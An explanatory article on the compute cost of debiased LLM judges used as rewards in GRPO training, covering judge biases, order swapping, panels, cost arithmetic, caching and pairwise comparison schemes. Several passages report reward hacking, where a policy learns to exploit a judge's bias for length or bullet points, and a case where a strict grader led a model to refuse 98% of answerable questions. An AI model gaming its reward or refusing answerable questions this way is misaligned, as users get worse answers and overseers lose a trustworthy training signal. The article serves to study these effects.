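# The compute cost of debiased AI judges as rewards in reinforcement learning

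## Rollouts, judges and the three ways of debiasing a judge

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. When a problem has a known solution, a short program can compute the reward by checking the answer against it. Tasks like writing a tactful email or a good summary have no answer key, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, grade what the first one wrote.

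Judges make systematic mistakes. They can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, or because it is long and neatly formatted. Most remedies involve running the judge more times or letting it write more before it decides. The extra computation is manageable when comparing a few finished models. During a training run, however, the judge may have to grade millions of answers, and these remedies multiply the computation spent on each one.

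### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is an answer the policy generates that receives a reward. On a longer task, such as repairing a program with tools, the rollout is the whole attempt. Many developers update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to the DeepSeekMath project. Older methods train a second large network to predict the reward an answer will receive. GRPO omits that network and calculates its baseline from the rollouts' rewards.

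A step goes like this. The training program picks a batch of prompts and has the policy answer each one several times, and the answers to one prompt form a group. A reward model or a judge scores every rollout in the group. The program then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how well that rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, m is the mean reward of the group, s is the standard deviation of those rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. Finally, the optimiser makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of rollouts with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty discourages large departures from the initial model.

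Suppose a judge gives four rollouts 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If the judge gives all four the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes, the group contributes no signal, although the judge still used compute to score all four rollouts.

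When the rollouts in a group are almost equally good, s is small, and dividing by it makes small differences in score count as much as large differences do in other groups. This includes differences that come only from the judge's errors. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, but its signal is weaker on hard prompts where only one or two rollouts succeed.

### Scalar, pointwise and pairwise scoring

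A scalar reward model takes the least compute of the usual scorers and generates no text. It is a language model whose text output the developers have replaced with a small linear layer, which maps the model's internal state at the last token to one number. Its input is a request ("Explain photosynthesis to a child") followed by one answer, with no scoring instructions, and its output is a score such as 1.7. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. The training treats the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Adding a constant to every score therefore doesn't change this probability, which suits GRPO.

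A pointwise judge also evaluates one answer at a time, but it writes its verdict as text. In the experiments of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, received the user's message, the policy's answer and a rubric, and returned a score that the program rescaled to between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a similar setup in which the judge also receives a reference answer and grades from 1 to 10.

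A pairwise judge decides which of two answers to the same request is better. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for this from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It contains an instruction to act as an impartial judge, the user's question, the answers of assistants A and B, and a request for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. To turn such verdicts into a reward, the program must compare each rollout with one or more others from its group and average the results, so the number of judge calls depends on how many pairs it forms. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a language model trained with reinforcement learning, reports comparing all pairs of rollouts for each prompt.

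A judge needs more compute than a scalar reward model, which needs only one pass. In favour of judges, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that reward models which generate text generalise better than scalar ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. Lambert observes, however, that they tend to score lower than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. Both can be true, because a benchmark tests a scorer on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

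### The biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured it on summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four models wrote the summaries under a fixed length budget, and four judges saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse half. The layout of the prompt mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, reversed 53% of its verdicts when the article came before the summaries and 33% when it came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

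*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), by contrast, found almost no position bias in five somewhat older judges, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 would mean always choosing the first answer. But those judges compared two identical answers and could call a tie, which makes the right verdict obvious. Rollouts from one policy are probably more like the Guardian summaries, which differ in wording but are similar in quality. Allowing ties also does not by itself make judges consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added that option to their plain prompt, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations, largely because judges called a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

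The size and direction of the bias also depend on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong bias towards the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Verdicts that change with the order of the answers are also unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference verdict on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did. The second range has to be near 50% because the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders, and exactly one of them can be right.

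Style bias is a tendency to prefer an answer for its length, formatting or tone, regardless of its content. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type). Four of them preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for those four judges, which suggests that easier reading alone does not explain the judges' preference.

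Length also biases most judges, if not all. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues enforced their length budget and 57% afterwards. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out that scalar reward models also favour longer responses, even though they score each answer alone and so have no first or second position to favour. A pointwise judge, which also scores each answer alone, can have the same length bias.

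Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's text higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect.

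Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in the one model they used as both writer and judge. Style may explain part of the difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared pool of story constraints, which don't reveal anyone's writing style, and self-preference disappeared under blind conditions. Much of what looks like self-preference may therefore be a preference for a familiar writing style.

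### Remedies from evaluation

Order swapping is the most common way to correct position bias. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the program combines the two verdicts. Soumik's version keeps the verdict if both calls agree and otherwise counts the pair as a tie.

A panel replaces the single judge with several different ones and combines their verdicts by voting or averaging, in the hope that their errors differ. Ansari and colleagues recommend drawing the panel from different model families for this reason. A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, which needs no extra call but makes each call longer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters that analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them.

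People also combine these. Zarei and colleagues had judges first write a reflection on each summary and then compare the two with a tie allowed, and this reduced disagreement between the orders by 44–65% relative to the same criterion-by-criterion protocol without either addition. (They measured consistency only, and did not check the verdicts against human preferences.)

These methods were developed for evaluation, where a judge runs once over a small, fixed set of answers. A single pass of the summary study took 2,400 verdicts per judge, and the whole medical study took 13,760. Soumik reports that order swapping, a rubric and written reasoning together cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. The 400 MT-Bench comparisons therefore cost about 40 cents with Gemini and six dollars with Claude, so there is little reason not to run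 the judge twice on each one.

### What changes in training

The first change is the number of verdicts the judge must give. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports runs of 1,000 steps with 128 rollouts per step, which makes 128,000 verdicts per run and about 5.2 million across its 41 training conditions. These were small experiments on a policy of 3 billion parameters, with a judge forty times that size. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports 128 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts per step. At that rate, a run passes 128,000 rollouts in 63 steps.

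A slow judge can also delay each training step, because in the standard form of these algorithms the scores must arrive before the policy's weights change. Lambert describes systems that let generation and training overlap, but the policy then learns from slightly outdated rollouts. Even in these systems, a rollout can't be used in an update until it has a reward.

The policy also changes in response to the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model in which a judge's score is the sum of the true reward, a bias term that depends on the answer, and noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the true reward.

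Putting that sum into the advantage formula shows which biases do harm. If the judge scores every rollout in a group too high by the same amount, the group mean rises by that amount too and the advantages don't change. A bias that differs between rollouts does change them. For example, if the four rewards are again 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, and the judge adds 0.25 to the third rollout because it uses bullet points, the third advantage rises from 0 to about +0.90, level with the best answer in the group. The second falls from 0 to −0.30, although that rollout is the same. Over many steps the policy learns to write bullet points.

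Self-preference should partly cancel in the same way, since all the rollouts in a group come from one policy. The remaining bias gives extra reward to whichever rollout sounds most like the judge. If the program assigns positions in the judge's prompt at random, position bias adds noise to the reward without pushing the policy in any direction, because the policy cannot choose where its rollouts appear.

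*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides direct evidence that patterned errors do more damage than random ones. It reports 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One grader made errors without any pattern, rewarding an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After training, 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions were ones this grader rewarded. On new questions the share was 35–36%, the level expected by chance.

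When a judge's errors follow a pattern, their effects spread to questions outside the training set. A grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In another case, with a training set of 750 questions, a strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the unseen questions of that kind that it had previously answered correctly.

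A bias measured before the run may also understate the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that a changing policy moves towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores become extrapolations. A judge's average accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward. It matters more whether its errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

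A developer who wants to use a debiased judge as a reward needs to know how much compute judging in a second order, a panel or a page of reasoning adds to each rollout, and which errors each one removes. The developer could use less compute by sending only some rollouts to the debiased judge, or by training a less compute-intensive reward model on its verdicts, but would need to check whether each of these methods still reduces the bias.

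## How to count the cost of one reward

The cost of a reward depends on how often the judge runs and how much text it handles each time:

cost per rollout = calls per rollout × (tokens read + tokens generated per call) × cost per token

Calls per rollout is the number of judge calls in a training step divided by the number of rollouts scored in it. Order swapping and panels raise this number. Written reasoning raises the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the judge generates per call. The compute per token depends mainly on the size of the judge.

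### Operations per token

The simplest unit of compute is one arithmetic operation. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read or generate a token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N. The extra 4N come from the backward pass, which computes how the error changes with the weights (2N) and with the inputs of each layer (another 2N). The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* gives the full derivation.

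N counts only active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, this judge had forty times as many parameters as the policy but needed less than twice as many operations per token.

The 2N rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, counts attention as 6SdL operations per token in training, where S is the length of the text, d the width of the model's internal state and L the number of layers. A forward pass needs a third of that. With the dimensions of Llama 3 8B (d = 4,096 and L = 32), attention adds about 6% to the 2N estimate at 3,500 tokens and about 50% at 32,000. The estimate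 is fine for judging ordinary chat answers but clearly too low for long agent transcripts.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy and the judge have 8 billion parameters each. An answer is 1,000 tokens long, the prompt and the judge's instructions total 500 tokens, and the judge generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Each group has eight rollouts.

Generating an answer takes 2N × 1,000 operations and training on it takes 6N × 1,000, which makes 8,000N, or 64 trillion. (This ignores the policy's own processing of the prompt. Some developers also run a frozen reference copy of the policy over every answer, which adds 2,000N and would lower the ratios below by a fifth.)

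A pointwise judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 1,000, so one call takes 2N × 2,500 = 5,000N FLOPs. The judge-to-policy ratio, which is the compute for judging a rollout divided by the compute for generating and training on it, is about 0.6.

A pairwise judge reads both answers, so a call takes 2N × 3,500 = 7,000N operations. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, or 3.5 calls per rollout, and judging all the pairs takes about 3 times as many operations as the rollouts. Order swapping doubles this to 7 calls per rollout and a ratio of about 6. Also using a panel of three judges of this size raises it to 21 calls per rollout and a ratio of about 18. A run with a million rollouts then needs 21 million judge calls, and judging takes up about 95% of its operations.

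A judge with ten times as many active parameters makes these ratios ten times larger. The ratios shrink if the policy writes a lot that the judge never reads. For example, if the policy reasons for 9,000 tokens before each 1,000-token answer and the judge sees only the answer, the rollout takes ten times as much compute and every ratio falls to a tenth of its value.

### GPU-hours, elapsed time and money

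Operations are a convenient measure because they do not depend on hardware or prices. But developers are limited by GPU-hours, days or money, and the same judge can be much more demanding by one of these measures than by another.

A run's GPU-hours are the number of GPUs it occupies multiplied by the hours it occupies them. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the H800, a data-centre GPU, at 989.5 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a million rollouts in the example would take 18 GPU-hours to generate and train on. Judging them would take another 11 GPU-hours with one pointwise call each, or 330 with 21 pairwise calls each. Real figures are several times higher because GPUs rarely run near their peak speed and a reserved GPU counts even when it is idle.

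Elapsed time is how long the developer waits for the run to finish. Judging does not add to this time if it happens while the policy is generating other answers.

Providers usually charge by the token, with a higher price for tokens generated than for tokens read. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a public rate of $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million generated for an open model of about 9 billion parameters. At this rate, a pairwise call in the example costs $0.0003, and 21 calls for each of a million rollouts cost $6,300. At the paper's prices for GPT-5-mini ($0.25 and $2.00), the same calls would cost about $55,000. The judge's reasoning makes up 29% of the operations in a pairwise call, but 67% of the price at the first rate and 76% at the second. Shortening what the judge writes is therefore the better first step for reducing the bill, even though what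 it reads accounts for most of the operations.

A provider can generate tokens faster by spreading a model over more GPUs, but each token then costs more, so elapsed time can fall while the money spent rises. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that without network delays between GPUs, doubling the cost per token would quadruple the speed. In practice, those delays limit the gain. Epoch AI also finds that achievable generation speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a judge with four times the parameters needs four times the operations per token but takes only about twice as long to generate each one.

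### Why generated tokens take longer

A GPU has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. When a judge reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so the GPU can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When the judge generates, each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU must fetch all the weights again for every new token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* therefore treats reading as limited by arithmetic speed and generation as usually limited by memory speed. *RL in the Wild* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning runs, similarly describes policy updates as limited by arithmetic and rollout generation as usually limited by memory.

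In the example, the judge's weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H800 can fetch 3.35 terabytes per second, so each generated token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 4.8 seconds. Reading the 2,500 tokens before them takes about 0.04 seconds at peak speed. A pairwise call running alone on the GPU therefore spends 99% of its time generating, even though reading accounts for most of its operations.

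Servers reduce the time per call by running many calls together, because one fetch of the weights can then produce a token for every call. But the GPU must also fetch each call's own stored record of the text so far. With Llama 3 8B's dimensions and 100 calls at once, generation takes at best about 0.17 seconds per call, which is still four times as long as reading. How To Scale Your Model says that on one of Google's chips, arithmetic replaces weight fetching as the limit at about 240 simultaneous calls, and that this number is hard to reach outside bulk processing. Judging rollouts is bulk processing, so a well-run judge server should be able to run more calls at once than a chat service, provided enough rollouts finish at about the same time.

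In the example, a scalar reward model of the same size reads at most 1,500 tokens per rollout, a ratio of just under 0.4. It uses only 40% fewer operations than a pointwise reasoning judge. But it generates no tokens, so on an otherwise idle GPU it takes about 0.02 seconds, compared with almost 5 seconds for the judge.

The best hardware also depends on the mix of reading and writing. *RollArt* compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. The H20 is a cheaper GPU with slower arithmetic but faster memory. On a game where the policy mostly reads, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s. On mathematics problems with long reasoning, the H20s were faster, taking 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s. The paper measured this on policies, but a reasoning judge that writes long verdicts has the same needs, so cheaper GPUs may well suit it.

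### Reusing text the judge has already read

As a model processes each token, it stores some intermediate results in the KV (key-value) cache to use when processing later tokens. A token's entries depend only on the text up to that point, so if two judge calls begin with exactly the same text, the server can keep the entries for that text from one call and reuse them in the other instead of recomputing them.

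To benefit from this, the program should put the instructions and the user's request at the start of the judge's prompt and the answers after them. The eight pointwise calls for a group then share 500 tokens, and pairwise calls with the same answer in first place share 1,500. To judge all 28 pairs in one order, the judge reads about 36,500 new tokens per group instead of 70,000. That total includes the 500 shared tokens, 1,000 for each of the eight answers in first place, and 1,000 for the second answer in each call.

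Swapping the order of the answers reduces the saving. The swapped prompt has the same 2,500 tokens, but only the first 500 still have the same text before them. The stored entries for answer A were computed with A first, and those for answer B with B after A, so the judge has to process both answers again. If the program ran the same judge a second time in the same order, the server could reuse all 2,500 tokens. A developer who compares all pairs recovers some of this saving, because answer B will usually have come first in a different pair, so only answer A has to be processed again. Both orders together then need 64,500 new tokens per group instead of 140,000.

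The models in a panel cannot share cache entries, because each model computes its own. Caching also doesn't reduce the number of tokens the judge generates, so with seven calls per rollout, the judge's reasoning alone keeps the ratio at 1.75 or more. At the $0.04 and $0.20 rates, with cached tokens free, reusing the cache cuts the operations for the swapped comparisons by 38% but their price by only 18%.

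| Judging method | Calls per rollout | Judge-to-policy ratio | Ratio with caching | GPU-hours per million rollouts, at peak speed | Price per million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7 | $60 |
| Pointwise, with reasoning | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 11 | $260 |
| All pairs, one order | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 55 | $1,050 |
| All pairs, both orders | 7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 110 | $2,100 |
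| All pairs, both orders, panel of three | 21 | 18.4 | 11.3 | 330 | $6,300 |

The GPU-hours and prices are for calls without caching, which is the safer assumption for planning. Cached entries take up GPU memory, about 0.2 gigabytes for a 1,500-token opening in the example, and they help only if the next call reaches the same server before the server deletes them.

### Where the judge runs

NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the training framework NeMo Gym, shows a typical layout. An agent server runs each rollout by sending requests to the model server that hosts the policy. When the rollout ends, a resources server inserts the policy's answer into the judge's prompt and sends the prompt to a model server. It then looks for a verdict label in the reply and converts the label into a number. One entry in the configuration file sets which model server does the judging. The tutorial uses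 the policy's own endpoint for simplicity. In production, according to NVIDIA, the judge typically has its own server entry, which can point to a model on the same machines, a remote cluster or a commercial service.

Several other settings correspond to terms in the cost formula. The tutorial limits the judge's output to 1,024 tokens. One of the framework's ready-made judges can run a second pass in swapped order. Another makes a separate call for each rubric item, so a ten-item rubric requires ten calls per rollout.

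An overloaded judge can also make rewards less accurate. NVIDIA lists timeouts during rollout batches as a common problem and recommends fewer simultaneous calls or more judge capacity. The tutorial's example trains a policy not to refuse harmless requests. A helpful answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and an unclear verdict or failed judge call earns 0.5. If all eight answers in a group are helpful but the judge call for one fails, that answer earns 0.5 while the others earn 1. Its reward is below the group average, so its advantage is negative and the policy learns to avoid it.

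Reserving GPUs for the judge prevents some of these problems but wastes capacity, because rollouts arrive in bursts. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the *RollArt* researchers, found that a judge with 7 billion parameters used on average about 22.6% of its reserved GPU's processing units. In *RollArt*, a judge of the same size had four of 32 GPUs to itself and used 7.4% of their capacity. The developer pays for all four GPUs, an eighth of the cluster, however little the judge uses them. Researchers at Meta and Yale gave the judge a much larger share, splitting their machines evenly between it and the policy.

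The two papers solve this differently. RollPacker runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. To save GPU memory, it keeps most of the judge's layers in CPU memory and streams them to the GPU when needed. RollArt argues that the judge and policy compete for memory on a shared GPU when both are busy, so it sends the judging to a serverless platform, which allocates GPUs on demand and can serve several training runs.

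In a test with three simultaneous runs, this raised the utilization of the judge's GPUs from 6% to 88% and cut the rollout time per step from 158 to 77 seconds. Rollouts were faster mostly because the policy took over the four GPUs previously reserved for the judge, which gave it eight instead of four. The judge did the same amount of work as before, and the serverless GPUs still cost money.

### Judging while the policy generates

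If judging starts only when all rollouts are finished, it adds its full duration to the step, but that can still be a small share of the total time. In RollPacker's measurements with a 14-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter judge and groups of eight, generation took 71% of the time, judging 7% and training 22%. In the worked example, a pointwise judge accounts for 38% of the operations. The judge in RollPacker was half the policy's size, and generation took so long partly because GPUs that had finished their answers sat idle until the longest one was complete. Three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000.

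That idle time is useful for judging. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, describes asynchronous scoring, in which the program requests a reward as soon as a rollout ends while the policy continues with the others. In RollPacker, asynchronous scoring made training 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times as fast for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies also had higher length limits, so generation took up more of each step and there was less to gain. (These runs mixed judged questions with mathematics and programming tasks, so the judge was responsible for only part of the delay.)

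Pairwise judging is harder to hide in this way, because a comparison cannot start until both answers exist. In a group of eight, the slowest answer belongs to seven of the 28 pairs, so a quarter of the calls must wait for it. This is 7 calls in one order, 14 with order swapping, and 42 with order swapping and a panel of three, compared with one call for a pointwise judge. With enough GPUs to run all 42 at once, the delay is about as long as one call, but those GPUs may be mostly idle for the rest of the step.

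On longer tasks, judging can begin before the rollout is complete. SeekJudge, from the paper by Wan and colleagues, judges agents that operate a computer through screenshots. It uses one model with 9 billion parameters in four roles. For every action, one role describes what changed on the screen and another identifies what the agent clicked on. When the agent has finished, a third role reads these notes as a timeline and can query the fourth about individual screenshots for up to eight rounds before giving its scores. A rollout of 15 actions therefore needs 30 short calls before the final assessment begins. The number of calls alone would be a poor measure of compute here, since each of these short calls reads at most two images.

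Wan and colleagues compared the cost of four judges on the same 43 cases. They priced tokens instead of GPU time, because GPU time also depends on how well each system runs its requests in parallel. SeekJudge was the cheapest at every trajectory length. An agent based on GPT-5.5 cost about a hundred times as much or more per judgment. It was also more accurate on the paper's own benchmark, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77.9 against SeekJudge's 74.2. In a case with 52 images, SeekJudge's longest single request had about 12,000 tokens, which cost about a twentieth of a cent to read at $0.04 per million tokens. The accounting somewhat favors SeekJudge, because it treats cached text as free and SeekJudge reuses a lot of text, but this can hardly explain a hundredfold gap.

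The judge can describe each action while the computer carries out the next one and the policy's GPUs are idle, because the description does not depend on what the agent does later. Wan and colleagues trained a policy of 8 billion parameters on three kinds of task, once with all judging after the rollout and once with this overlap. Without overlap, a round of interaction took 58.5 seconds on average, of which 18.3 were overhead, mostly waiting for the judge. With overlap, the round took 48.8 seconds and the overhead fell to 7.9. The saving was largest for tasks in the Chrome browser, where overhead fell from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds, and smallest for operating-system tasks, where it fell from 10.2 to 6.2. Some delay remains because the final assessment has to wait for the agent's last action.

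## How many comparisons a group of rollouts needs

Turning pairwise verdicts into a reward for every rollout requires a rule for which answers to compare and how to combine the results. This rule also determines the number of judge calls, which can range from less than one to more than thirty per rollout.

### Counting the calls

For a group of m rollouts, the simplest method is to compare each rollout with one reference answer, which takes m judge calls. Comparing every rollout with every other takes m(m−1)/2 calls, and comparing each rollout with n fixed reference answers, or anchors, takes m × n.

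Tournaments skip some pairs. In a knockout, the program pairs off the rollouts, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. Each call removes one rollout, so a knockout takes m − 1 calls. A seeded knockout first compares each rollout with the same reference answer, to keep strong rollouts from meeting early, which roughly doubles the number of calls. In a Swiss-style tournament, no rollout is dropped, and the program pairs rollouts with equal records in each round. With log₂ m rounds of m/2 comparisons, a Swiss-style tournament takes (m/2) log₂ m calls.

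| Rule | Calls per group | m = 8 | m = 16 | m = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference answer | m | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| All pairs | m(m−1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Eight anchors | 8m | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| Knockout | m − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Seeded knockout | 2m − 2 | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Swiss-style | (m/2) log₂ m | 12 | 32 | 192 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles all of these counts. In the previous section's worked example, each pairwise call per rollout adds about 0.9 to the judge-to-policy ratio. For a group of 64 rollouts, comparing all pairs would bring the ratio to nearly 28, while a seeded knockout would bring it to 1.7. Comparing each rollout with eight anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs only when the group has more than 17 rollouts.

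### From verdicts to rewards

Take four rollouts whose true order is A, B, C, D, and a judge that makes no mistakes. If the program compares all pairs, A wins three times, B twice, C once and D never. Dividing by the three comparisons each rollout took part in gives rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the GRPO formula turns these into advantages. The other rules produce different advantages from the same four answers:

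| Rule | Calls | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| One reference, between B and C in quality | 4 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two anchors, one between A and B, one between C and D | 8 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Knockout starting with A–D and B–C | 3 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Knockout starting with A–B and C–D | 3 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

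Comparing each answer with the single reference doesn't distinguish A from B. The knockout finds the best answer with only three calls, but with unlucky pairings it rewards C above B.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing rollouts because pointwise scores bunch together as the policy improves. In its example, all the scores in a group lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and scores vary about as much when the same answer is judged again as they do between different answers. GRPO then magnifies this noise when it divides by the standard deviation.

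Ranking has a related weakness. If the program compares all pairs and the verdicts are consistent, the four advantages in the example are always +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however similar the answers are. When the rollouts are equally good, a judge that slightly prefers bullet points may well rank them by their bullet points. Comparing answers therefore does not remove style bias, and when the answers are nearly equal in quality, that bias can separate their rewards as much as a large difference in quality would.

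### Verdicts that form a cycle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such verdicts are non-transitive, and no ranking can agree with all three. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for these cycles among three models' answers to the same prompts, with the judge comparing every pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4% of prompts produced a cycle when the models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% did when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in both cases. Position bias caused some of the cycles but not all.

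These judges are old, but rollouts from one policy are usually close in quality, which makes them harder to compare. A group of eight rollouts also contains 56 sets of three, so even if only 4% of those sets formed cycles, the average group would have about two cycles.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out that a cycle may involve only the weaker answers and leave a clear overall winner. A clear winner is enough for choosing the best answer, but GRPO also uses the ranking of the others.

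The harm a cycle does depends on which pairs the program compares. If it compares every pair, the cycle gives A, B and C one win each and favours none of them. If it compares A and B only with C, B wins and A loses, so B gets a higher reward than A, although the judge prefers A when it compares the two directly. Xu and colleagues saw this happen with whole models. GPT-4o ranked above an older GPT-4 when Llama-3-70B was the reference model and below it when Claude 3 Opus was.

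A single reference also stops being useful if it is much better or worse than the rollouts. If each of eight rollouts has a 90% chance of beating it, all eight win in 43% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups when the reward is only a win or a loss. A developer can avoid an outdated reference by picking a current rollout at random, as the earlier method Writing-Zero does, but Zhang and colleagues note that this still gives only a coarse, two-valued signal.

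### All pairs and anchors in training

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules in the same training setup. They trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise reasoning judge on the same 40,500 human preferences, and the judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations. They then used each as the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy, with 7,500 training prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

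Their baseline compares each rollout with one reference answer from the current policy. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the rollout being better. When the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability is usually close to 0 or 1. In a related test with a pointwise judge, only 12% of the probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

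The two new schemes count wins instead. One compares all pairs of rollouts, and the other compares each rollout with eight anchors that a fixed reference model wrote before training. Because the anchors don't change, the standard stays the same while the policy improves. In both schemes, the program puts the two answers in random order.

Wang and colleagues also tried voting, in which the judge repeats every comparison eight times and the majority decides. When they used voting on all pairs, they also removed cycles by accepting the verdicts with the clearest majorities first and discarding any later verdict that would complete a cycle. Removing cycles this way needs no extra judge calls.

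The table shows their results with 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before answering. The group size and the number of anchors and votes determine the call counts.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Calls per rollout | Training hours | AlpacaEval2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 1 | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| One reference, probability as reward | 8 | 1 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
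| All pairs | 28 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 8 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| All pairs, eight votes, cycle repair | 224 | 28 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 64 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

AlpacaEval2 measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. A policy could still raise this score through formatting, but better style can't explain why accuracy also rose on MATH-500, whose problems have known solutions. Accuracy was 41.2% with the baseline, 46.4% with all pairs and 47.8% with anchors.

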